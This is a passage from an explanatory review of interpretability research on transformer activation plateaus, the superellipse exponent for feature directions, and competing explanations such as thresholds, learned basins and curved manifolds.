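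For each pair, the threshold was half the highest response of the less responsive direction, so both directions were certain to pass it. The researchers had first tried one threshold for all pairs. But when they measured the response as KL divergence, the most responsive directions were up to 70 times as responsive as the least responsive ones, so some never reached the common threshold and others passed it almost immediately. Separate thresholds solve this problem, but the threshold for a pair of weak directions is then much lower than for a pair of strong ones.

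The main example is a pair of contrastive directions for wealth and gender. The fitted exponent was 2.40, and the measured points were on average 1.2% away from the fitted curve. A circle ($p = 2$) would be about 3% away from an exact superellipse with that exponent. The data for this pair therefore favour 2.40, but the two curves are so close that a good fit is only weak evidence that the response model is right in general.

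The mixture of the wealth and gender directions also had a sensible meaning. Given the prompt "The other day I met someone who", Gemma wrote about a man who could not afford food when its activations were rotated towards poverty, a woman wearing earrings when they were rotated towards female, and a homeless woman when they were rotated towards both. So a lack of meaning does not explain why the model responded later to the mixture.

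The fit describes a typical response, but individual texts varied. The advantage of these two directions over isotropic random ones held in at least 63% of the texts at every angle.

### Six kinds of direction

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested three kinds of candidate feature direction:

- **Contrastive:** 33 directions, made up of 14 opposites such as past and present tense, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. Each language was compared with English prompts.
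- **SAE:** the 33 directions that were most active across 10,000 pieces of web text, out of about 16,000 in the SAE.
- **Searched:** directions found with Mack and Turner's method, which looks for the largest change in a later layer.

They also tested three controls: isotropic random directions, the top principal components of the 10,000 activations, and "random differences". Each random difference was the average of 30 differences between randomly paired activations.

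| Kind of direction | Mean $p$ | 95% interval for the mean | Median $p$ | Extra push for an even mixture, at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| Searched | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 | −0.5% |
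| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 | 0.3% |

The last column follows from the superellipse formula for two equally sensitive directions. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling directions rather than pairs. This is the right choice because 33 directions can form 528 pairs, and pairs that share a direction are not independent.

The intervals for contrastive and SAE directions lie above those of all three controls, although the SAE interval is only slightly above the one for principal components. The interval for searched directions starts at 2.01 and overlaps with all three control intervals.

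Comparing the means with exactly 2 can also slightly overstate the evidence for privileged directions, because random scatter alone can raise the mean a little. Suppose that equal mixtures of two random directions need 5% more push than the pure directions half of the time, and 5% less the other half. The corresponding exponents are 2.33 and 1.74, which average 2.03, the same as the mean for isotropic directions. Scatter should affect the median much less, so the medians of 2.30, 2.19 and 2.16 are more reliable evidence.

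The contrastive result covers only 318 of the 528 possible pairs. The researchers left out pairs with a cosine similarity of 0.1 or more, because making two overlapping directions perpendicular changes at least one of them, which may then no longer represent its concept. This precaution was sensible, but it excludes closely related concepts, whose features would interfere with each other most in superposition. The experiment therefore does not test error correction in the cases where it would be most useful.

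### What the controls can rule out

Isotropic random directions would give an exponent close to 2 in almost any model, as in the small test network, because mixing two of them gives another random direction.

Much the same applies to random differences. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim consider them their most stringent control because they are built like contrastive directions without sharing a concept. But averaging 30 unrelated differences blends so many features that the result is close to a covariance-matched random direction, and mixing two such directions produces another of the same kind.

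These controls still show that the threshold, the median over texts and the fitting procedure don't produce exponents well above 2 by themselves.

Principal components are a more informative control, because a mixture of two principal components is generally not a principal component. They are specific directions along which activations vary a lot, and they could have turned out to be privileged. Their median exponent of 1.97 is evidence against the idea that any such direction will have a high exponent. A stricter control would use other specific, repeatable directions that are known not to be features, but finding them is about as difficult as finding the features.

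### Directions chosen for their effect

Another problem is that the search selects directions that change later layers a lot, which might raise their exponent even if they have nothing to do with features.

If the response were purely quadratic, the search would return the axis with the largest eigenvalue. If each new direction also had to be perpendicular to the earlier ones, it would then return the axes with the next largest eigenvalues. The boundary in the plane of any two such axes would be an exact ellipse, so $p$ would be 2.

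But the response could have many separate peaks for some unrelated reason, such as accidental irregularities from training. The search ends at the top of a peak. An even mixture of two directions found this way lies away from both peaks and will usually be less effective than either direction, which gives an exponent above 2. So a high exponent for searched directions would show that the response isn't quadratic, but not that its peaks are features. Measuring $p$ on different texts from those used in the search should reduce this bias, because some of the peaks will not carry over.

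Searched directions have the lowest mean exponent of the three kinds of candidate, even though selection should have helped them. They add little to the case for feature-specific error correction. The contrastive and SAE results do not have this selection problem, because the researchers chose those directions without looking at the model's response.

### Rotation away from the candidate directions

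If the exponent is high because of where the contrastive directions point, tilting them towards random directions should lower it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tilted the directions from 40 contrastive pairs step by step, each towards its own random perpendicular direction. They repeated this with four sets of random directions. The median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0.

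The gradual decline in this curve is more informative than its endpoint, because fully tilted directions are random by construction. If the random part of a tilted direction had no effect on Gemma, tilting would only weaken the perturbation. The pure directions and their mixtures would all need to be longer by the same factor, and the exponent would not change. The decline therefore suggests that many small effects from the random part add up and help to end the plateau. Such effects could also be lowering the exponent of the original contrastive directions.

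### Other models and settings

The researchers repeated the contrastive test in five more models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-1.7B, Yi-1.5-9B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Aya-Expanse-8B. In Gemma, they also changed the following settings one at a time:

- They added the perturbation instead of rotating the activation.
- They perturbed layer 5, 10 or 20 instead of layer 2.
- They measured the response at layer 30 or 35 instead of layer 40.
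- They used cosine distance or KL divergence instead of L2 distance.
- They halved or doubled the threshold.
- They took the starting texts from English Wikipedia, Chinese Wikipedia or a collection of computer code.
- They perturbed a different token position.

Across all these variations, the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 and the median between 2.11 and 2.50. With those medians, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs 2% to 7% more push than either direction alone.

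This consistency makes it unlikely that the contrastive result is a fluke of one model or measure. Doubling the threshold is a fairly strict test, because the new threshold equals the highest response that the weaker direction reaches. But the concepts stayed the same throughout, so the variations do little to rule out a flaw in the prompts. If the prompts for two concepts also differed unintentionally, for example in style or last token, every model would have received the same flawed contrast.

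### How much an exponent of 2.3 explains

The effect is consistent but small. In the earlier calculation for equally important features, an exponent of 2.3 made a feature direction only about 3% more sensitive than a random one. So if the true exponent is 2.3, it can't explain the large gaps between contrastive and random directions that the same researchers found in March. Those gaps would have to come mainly from later layers giving more weight to some features than to others, which is equally possible with a quadratic response.

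Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the exponent of 2.3 is probably a lower bound, because contrastive directions only approximate the model's features, and misalignment between directions and features lowered the exponent in their small test network.

But in that network they tilted the directions towards random ones, whereas a contrastive direction may contain a few specific extra features. Suppose that the wealth direction is a blend of "poor" and "informal", that the gender direction is a blend of "female" and "family", and that all four features are perpendicular. Under the response model, a push of length $a$ towards a mixture of the two directions at angle $\varphi$ gives

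$$\sum_i w_i\,|\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}|^p = a^p\left(W_1\cos^p\varphi + W_2\sin^p\varphi\right)$$

where $W_1$ collects the contributions of "poor" and "informal", and $W_2$ those of "female" and "family". The formula for two single features has exactly the same form. Each blend needs a longer push than a single feature would, but the fit measures each direction in units of its own plateau-breaking size, so this difference drops out.

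An exponent above 2 can therefore show that two directions depend on different features, but not that either direction is a single feature. This also means that blending a few extra features into a direction need not lower $p$. If contrastive directions are misaligned mainly because they include a few extra features, the true exponent may be close to 2.3.

The mixing test can detect that a direction is a blend if mixing it with the other direction separates its parts. For example, an even mixture of "poor plus informal" and "poor minus informal" is simply "poor". If the true exponent is 2.3, this mixture would end the plateau about 4% sooner than either direction alone, which corresponds to a fitted exponent of about 1.8. Experimenters could look for blends by mixing each candidate with many other directions and checking whether any mixture is more sensitive than the candidate.

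### Why SAE directions can look both random and privileged

The SAE exponent of 2.28 seems to conflict with the results of Lee and Heimersheim and of the March experiments described in *Finding features in Transformers* (2026). In both, SAE directions often had no more effect than covariance-matched random directions.

But the earlier experiments compared SAE directions with random directions, whereas $p$ compares them only with their own mixtures. Suppose that the plateau ends at 30 degrees along each of two SAE directions and along a typical random difference. By the earlier measure, the SAE directions would be no better than random. With an exponent of 2.28, however, the plateau along an even mixture of the two would last until about 31.5 degrees, so the model would still be more sensitive to each SAE direction than to their mixture.

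The separate thresholds add to this difference. Two SAE directions with only weak effects also have a low threshold, so the pair can have a well-defined exponent at a response level that a contrastive direction would pass much earlier.

The researchers also chose the SAE directions differently in each study. Lee and Heimersheim drew them at random from those that were inactive in the current text. The main test in March used the ten directions most active on each prompt. The June study used the 33 most active directions across 10,000 texts, about 0.2% of the directions in the SAE. Directions that are active so often or strongly may be closer to something the model uses than a typical SAE direction. They may also already be active in the starting text, in which case the test strengthens existing features instead of switching on new ones.

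Two measurements would help separate these explanations. One is the exponent of randomly chosen SAE directions, which might be close to 2. The other is a direct comparison of the plateau-breaking angles of the 33 most active SAE directions with those of random differences.

### Searching for a high exponent

Measuring $p$ doesn't require labelled examples or a concept chosen in advance, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried to find features by searching for directions with the highest exponent. In preliminary experiments, the search found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features. They concluded that an exponent above 2 seems to be necessary but not sufficient for a feature.

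The argument about blends offers one possible reason, since a blend of several features can have the same exponent as a single feature. Another is that a search can exploit directions that cancel each other's effects. Take a purely quadratic response with two perpendicular axes, where a push of length 1 gives a response of 4 along the first and 1 along the second. No mixture of the two axes behaves unusually. But a search could choose these two directions instead:

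$$\mathbf{v}_1 = \frac{\mathbf{e}_1 + \mathbf{e}_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_2 = \frac{-\mathbf{e}_1 + \mathbf{e}_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Each direction has a response of 2.5. Their even mixture, $\mathbf{e}_2$, has a response of only 1, so it needs a push 58% longer than either direction alone. Even completely independent thresholds would require a push only 41% longer. The pair therefore appears more strongly privileged than any exponent allows, although the response is quadratic and privileges neither direction.

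The problem shows up in the difference between the two directions, which points along $\mathbf{e}_1$ and has a response of 4. A search that required both the sum and the difference to be less effective than the pure directions would reject this pair. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest trying the search in their small test network, where the true features are known. That experiment could show whether a stricter objective finds features or only a different kind of false positive.

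In the main experiments, the researchers did not select pairs based on their exponents, and the random controls' medians of 2.02 suggest that cancellation and reinforcement average out.

### Word directions that fail the test

In a follow-up in the summer of 2026, the exponent conflicted with another way of finding directions, Anthropic's J-lens, which assigns a direction to each token in a model's vocabulary. According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the J-lens gives access to a kind of working memory where a model keeps intermediate results. The reviewers replicated the core claims of Anthropic's paper in the open model Qwen3.6-27B.

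Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the exponent of J-lens directions in the same model, at the suggestion of interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Ferreira da Silva reports in *Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform* that these directions did not appear to be aligned with the model's features or privileged by its error correction. Contrastive directions in this model did have exponents above 2.

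The researchers tested 100 pairs of Chinese words, selected for low overlap from a pool of 1,200. Ferreira da Silva explains that they perturbed layer 36 of 64 because the working memory occupies roughly the middle of the model and the mixing test works best far from the output. English words were harder to test. Their directions overlapped so much that only one pair met the usual limit of 0.1, and the researchers had to raise it to 0.25. They could not explain this difference between the two languages.

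The result made them trust the J-lens less. It also made them trust their own method less, because the J-lens otherwise seems to work well.

Both methods could be right, because a direction can be useful for reading a model's intermediate results even if the model doesn't suppress noise along it. But if Qwen uses the J-lens directions as features in its computation, then a feature can have an exponent of about 2, and a test that requires an exponent above 2 could miss real features as well as accept false ones.

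## Explanations that do not need computation in superposition

Plateaus, sensitive directions and exponents above 2 could have causes other than computation in superposition. Heimersheim and Mendel warned in 2024 that their results might have trivial explanations and asked readers to suggest some. Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote the theory paper with Hänni and colleagues, suggested one that did not involve superposition.

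### Correct behaviour and fixed read-offs

Chan assumed that the model behaves correctly on familiar inputs, where many small changes to the text don't change the right answer. Chan also assumed that the model encodes information along particular directions, which later layers read.

Chan considered an exam question that follows five solved examples. Replacing the examples with five others changes the activations a little but not the right answer. The output of a model that answers well therefore can't change much, so there should be plateaus around real activations. Training does not reward stability far from real activations. Sensitive directions follow from the fixed read-offs, since a random push barely changes any one read-off. Chan concluded that the experiments mostly confirmed that the measuring techniques worked.

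Heimersheim agreed that the results could not show whether a model uses superposition. The post had assumed superposition and asked about error correction. But Heimersheim objected that correct behaviour is not an explanation, because it doesn't say how the model becomes insensitive, and considered three possibilities:

- The probabilities change, but the top answer stays the same. KL divergence would register such a change.
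- The perturbation survives to the end of the model, and the final conversion into probabilities hides it. The earlier test at the 12th layer, where the difference between real and random directions disappeared, is evidence against this.
- Later layers respond less to perturbations of familiar activations. Heimersheim considered this the most likely, and the L2 distances support it, but it still needs a mechanism.

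The 12th-layer test only compared directions, and Heimersheim later doubted that comparison because of its baselines. The test also doesn't rule out that the final conversion contributes to the plateaus themselves.

Chan's explanation of sensitive directions needs more than fixed read-offs. Suppose a model reads $n$ perpendicular directions in a $d$-dimensional space, weights them equally, and responds to the sum of the squared read-offs. To get the same response, a random push has to be $\sqrt{d/n}$ times as long as a push along a read direction. That is twice as long with 192 read directions in 768 dimensions, but with 768 read directions, all directions are equally sensitive.

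In either case, a mixture of two read directions is as effective as each of them, so $p$ is 2. The same reasoning explains local peaks of sensitivity, as Chan thought it would, only if the model also has thresholds or something like them. The exponents above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured for concept directions are therefore evidence against purely linear read-offs. They are compatible with read-offs followed by thresholds, which Heimersheim had already mentioned in reply as a possible mechanism.

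### Cancellation without thresholds

A model can also become less sensitive through linear cancellation. Patrawala and colleagues studied this in Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. They calculated the Jacobian of a layer's contribution to the residual stream and took its symmetric part. If a small perturbation points along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, its component in that direction after the layer is

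$$(1+\lambda)$$

times what it was before. An eigenvalue of −1 removes this component completely, and a positive eigenvalue amplifies it.

About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative. Where a layer opposed the previous layer's contribution, the main directions of that contribution had eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5, so the layer cancelled some directions and reinforced others. The model learns this behaviour during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, there was no consistent sign of it after 5% of training, but it had begun to appear by 21%.

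Cancellation can explain why a perturbation has little effect and why some directions have more effect than others. But exactly linear cancellation would reduce small and large perturbations by the same proportion, so the plateau would have no sharp end and $p$ would be 2. Patrawala and colleagues also found no such opposition between adjacent layers in GPT-2, which has clear plateaus. Linear cancellation may contribute to insensitivity in newer models, but it can't be the general cause of plateaus.

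### Learned robustness

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggested that plateaus could instead reflect learned robustness. Training might create broad basins around familiar activations, and later layers would bring the points in each basin closer together. The model would then be stable around whole activations, without a separate threshold for each feature.

Finlayson and colleagues provide the most extensive evidence for basins. They gave Llama synthetic activations and checked at each layer whether these had moved into the kind of region where natural activations lie. They identified such regions by how much a layer lengthens the activations in and around them. A vector with a random direction and a realistic length moved into such a region almost immediately. A vector made by shuffling coordinates between natural activations took longer but ended up with a natural profile.

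The basin an activation lay in also predicted what the model would write. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from helpful answers lay in different basins along the refusal direction. The researchers asked why the sky is blue and moved only the activation of the first response token into the refusal basin. The model refused to answer, and the activations of later tokens tended to lie in the refusal basin too.

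In another test, they steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese and chose the strength separately for each token, so that the activation landed at the bottom of the neighbouring basin. On 10,000 tokens of general web text, the model's top prediction was Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength, tuned on Wikipedia text, and 82.4% when the ideal strength for each token was chosen with hindsight. The basins are therefore useful for deciding how far to push, but the improvement over a fixed strength was modest.

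Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) provide weaker evidence in *Transformer Dynamics*. They replaced Llama 3.1 8B's activations with points on a grid in a two-dimensional plane and followed them through the next layers. Points inserted at layers 7, 15 and 23 tended to return towards the normal path, while points inserted at the first or last layer often ended up far from it. The experiment used a single prompt and tracked two of 4,096 dimensions. If later layers add similar vectors to every activation, different starting points could appear to converge without any correction.

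*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also reports that later layers could partly undo perturbations made at an early layer in narrow subspaces closely related to the prediction. Perturbing the rest of the stream changed the output 50 to 1,000 times as much as perturbing those subspaces. This ratio compares total effects, and the rest of the stream includes nearly all the dimensions.

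Other results make the simple-basin explanation less convincing. *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026) searched two GPT-2 and two Pythia models for directions that a layer's update would leave unchanged. Of 111 candidates, only 9 attracted nearby directions and 11 repelled them. The other 91 were saddles, which attract from some sides and repel towards others. This doesn't rule out basins that form over many layers, because an activation passes through each layer only once and never has to settle. A saddle also dampens some perturbations and amplifies others, as we would expect in a model with sensitive directions.

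### Telling basins from separate thresholds

Separate thresholds also create basins. If a model turns each of $n$ features on or off at its own threshold, each combination of on and off features has its own region, giving up to $2^n$ regions. The two basins along the refusal direction could be the two sides of one threshold.

Basins can also produce high exponents. Suppose two perpendicular concept directions each lead to a neighbouring basin, across a flat border perpendicular to that direction. A push leaves its basin as soon as it crosses either border, so the boundary is the same square that independent thresholds produce, where $p$ has no upper limit. Softer borders, or borders in slightly different places for different texts, would lower the exponent. Learned robustness is therefore compatible with the measured 2.3 but doesn't predict it.

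The layout of the basins is more informative. Finlayson and colleagues mapped a plane through the English–Chinese and English–Greek directions in Llama and found three regions with a T-shaped border. The English region was the largest. Independent thresholds for "Chinese" and "Greek" would give four regions with a cross-shaped border, including one where both are on. So at least these languages seem to exclude each other.

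This layout could give an exponent below 2. If one straight border separated English from both other languages, a push along an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions would cross it after 29% less distance than a push along either direction alone, which corresponds to $p = 1$. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim excluded many pairs of natural languages because their directions overlapped too much, so their average is weak evidence about such cases.

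In the earlier example with ten active features and a threshold of 0.5, the highest read-off of a random synthetic activation of the same length is typically about 0.46. This is below the threshold, so usually no feature turns on, and two such activations share the region where every feature is off. This fits the finding that synthetic activations in Llama, OLMo and Qwen generally share one basin.

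But in the threshold model, that region should also form a plateau about as long as the one around a real activation. In GPT-2, Heimersheim and Mendel saw no plateau around synthetic activations, and activations made from unfamiliar combinations of SAE directions had shorter plateaus than real ones. Learned robustness explains both results more easily, unless the SAE directions are far from GPT-2's true features and its activations differ a lot from those in the simple model.

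Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replied that their main result doesn't depend on what causes plateaus. The model responds sooner to concept directions than to mixtures of them, and random directions show no such difference. This is a good reply to the claim that nothing about concept directions is special, but it doesn't show that the difference serves to remove interference.

### Activations on a curved surface

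Real activations may also lie close to a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the full space. Later layers could then move points that are off the surface back to it. Such a model would correct errors without having features that correspond to the same direction everywhere. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim thought this explanation would be broadly consistent with their observations.

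In a 4,096-dimensional space, about a tenth of a random perturbation's length would lie along a 40-dimensional surface. If later layers removed the rest, a random perturbation would need to be about ten times as long as one along the surface to have the same effect. A contrastive direction from matched prompts probably follows the surface more closely than the difference between two unrelated texts, so the output should be more sensitive to it.

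$p$ should be close to 2 where the surface is nearly flat and the output changes smoothly along it. $p$ could be higher if two concepts corresponded to separate branches of the surface, because a mixture of the two would point into the gap between the branches. The mixture of poverty and female in Gemma doesn't look like such a case, since the model responded to it with a sensible description of a homeless woman.

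The best evidence for curved surfaces comes from Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Days of the week and months formed loops, while letters and ages formed open curves. The researchers did the same for the model's output probabilities, then compared the distances between answers in activation space with those in probability space.

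| Concept | Correlation with output distance, measured along the activation curve | Correlation when measured in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

They then moved activations from one answer to another. Along the curve, the probability passed smoothly through the answers in between, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along a straight line, it jumped between answers that were not neighbours. Near the middle of some paths, all unrelated tokens together had a higher probability than any single answer.

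If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 22% as far from the centre as the days themselves. An activation in the middle of that path therefore carries little information about any day.

These results show that some concepts don't correspond to single directions, and that following the curve has different effects from cutting across it. They don't support the idea that later layers move stray activations back to the curve, because the straight paths should then have produced natural outputs too. However, Wurgaft and colleagues changed activations at layer 28 of 32, which left few layers to correct them. For the same reason, the smooth changes along the curve are weak evidence against plateaus. An experiment at an early layer would be more informative, but it would need a concept that the model already represents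 there, such as a weekday named in the last token.

Curved features are compatible with superposition, because the planes that contain different loops can overlap just as single directions can, but they are harder to reconcile with one threshold per direction. Suppose a model applies a single threshold to the strength of a weekday signal, regardless of the day. All directions within the weekday plane would then be equally sensitive, and a pair of them would have an exponent $p$ of 2, while pairing one of them with a direction for an unrelated concept would give a higher exponent. Measuring $p$ for both kinds of pair would test this.

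The consistency of the concept directions is a good argument against explaining the results by curvature alone. A curved surface generally changes direction from place to place, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim applied the same concept directions to 30 unrelated texts and still found exponents above 2. A direction with a similar role at so many starting points is close to what researchers usually mean by a feature. But they used the median response, which could hide texts where the direction played no special role. Basins and curved surfaces may also both exist, at different scales. Finlayson and colleagues expect that very similar activations, such as those for one token in slightly different contexts, may lie on a low-dimensional surface.

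### Thresholds without superposition

The hardest alternative to rule out keeps the thresholds and drops only the superposition. Suppose that a model has $n$ features, that $n$ is no larger than the number of dimensions $d$, and that the feature directions $\mathbf{f}_i$ are perpendicular. Let the response to a perturbation $\mathbf{v}$ be

$$R(\mathbf{v}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\mathbf{f}_i \cdot \mathbf{v})^4$$

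and let the plateau end when $R$ reaches 1. A push along one feature then ends the plateau at a length of 1. At half that length, the response is only 1/16, so the plateau is fairly flat.

This is the earlier response model with equal weights and $p = 4$, so a push along an even mixture of two features must be about 19% longer than a push along either feature alone to produce the same response. For an isotropic random push of length $a$, with as many features as dimensions, the response is about $3a^4/d$. In 4,096 dimensions, a random push would have to be 6.1 times as long as a push along a feature to match its response.

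This model has plateaus, sensitive directions, local peaks of sensitivity and a high exponent, but its features don't overlap. Its thresholds are also plausible, because a layer that distinguishes French text from English text has to treat many slightly different activations alike and ignore weak evidence for the wrong language, even if no other feature interferes.

The quadratic-form argument shows that a model with $p = 2$ cannot privilege more directions than it has dimensions, so error correction for superposed features needs an exponent above 2. But an exponent above 2 shows only that a model privileges certain directions over their mixtures. The model may still have no more of these directions than dimensions.

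Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested far too few directions to fill this gap. They used 33 concept directions in Gemma-2-9B, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions, so all 33 could be perpendicular. They also excluded pairs with substantial overlap and made the remaining pairs exactly perpendicular before measuring them. This makes the exponent easier to interpret but removes most of the information about how the model handles overlapping features.

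A much larger set of directions could provide better evidence. The SAE has about 16,000 directions, so if more than about 22% of them were separate peaks of sensitivity, the peaks would outnumber Gemma's dimensions. Researchers could estimate the share from a random sample. They would have to exclude near copies and test each direction against many others, because blends of several perpendicular features can also have exponents above 2.

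Even this would not show whether the model computes in superposition or only stores features that way. A more direct test would be to reduce the overlap between features and check whether the plateaus change. If the thresholds exist to suppress interference, a model trained with more dimensions for the same features should need less suppression.

### Which results separate the explanations

The table compares the explanations with the main observations. "Yes" means that an explanation predicts the result, "no" that its simplest form predicts something else, and "possible" that it needs a further assumption. Several results distinguish explanations based on thresholds from those based on basins, curved surfaces or linear read-offs. None distinguishes overlapping features from perpendicular ones, and the first two columns are the same in every row.

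| Observation | Thresholds, overlapping features | Thresholds, perpendicular features | Correct behaviour, linear read-offs | Learned basins | Curved surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateaus appear only with training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plateaus end in a sharp rise | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Possible |
| Contrastive directions end plateaus sooner than random differences | Yes | Yes | Possible | Possible | Yes |
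| $p$ is above 2 for contrastive directions and about 2 for controls | Yes | Yes | No | Possible | Possible |
| GPT-2's plateaus are missing or shorter around synthetic activations | No | No | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Three languages have three regions with a T-shaped border | No | No | Possible | Yes | Possible |
| Outputs change smoothly along the weekday curve but jump across it | No | No | Possible | Possible | Yes |
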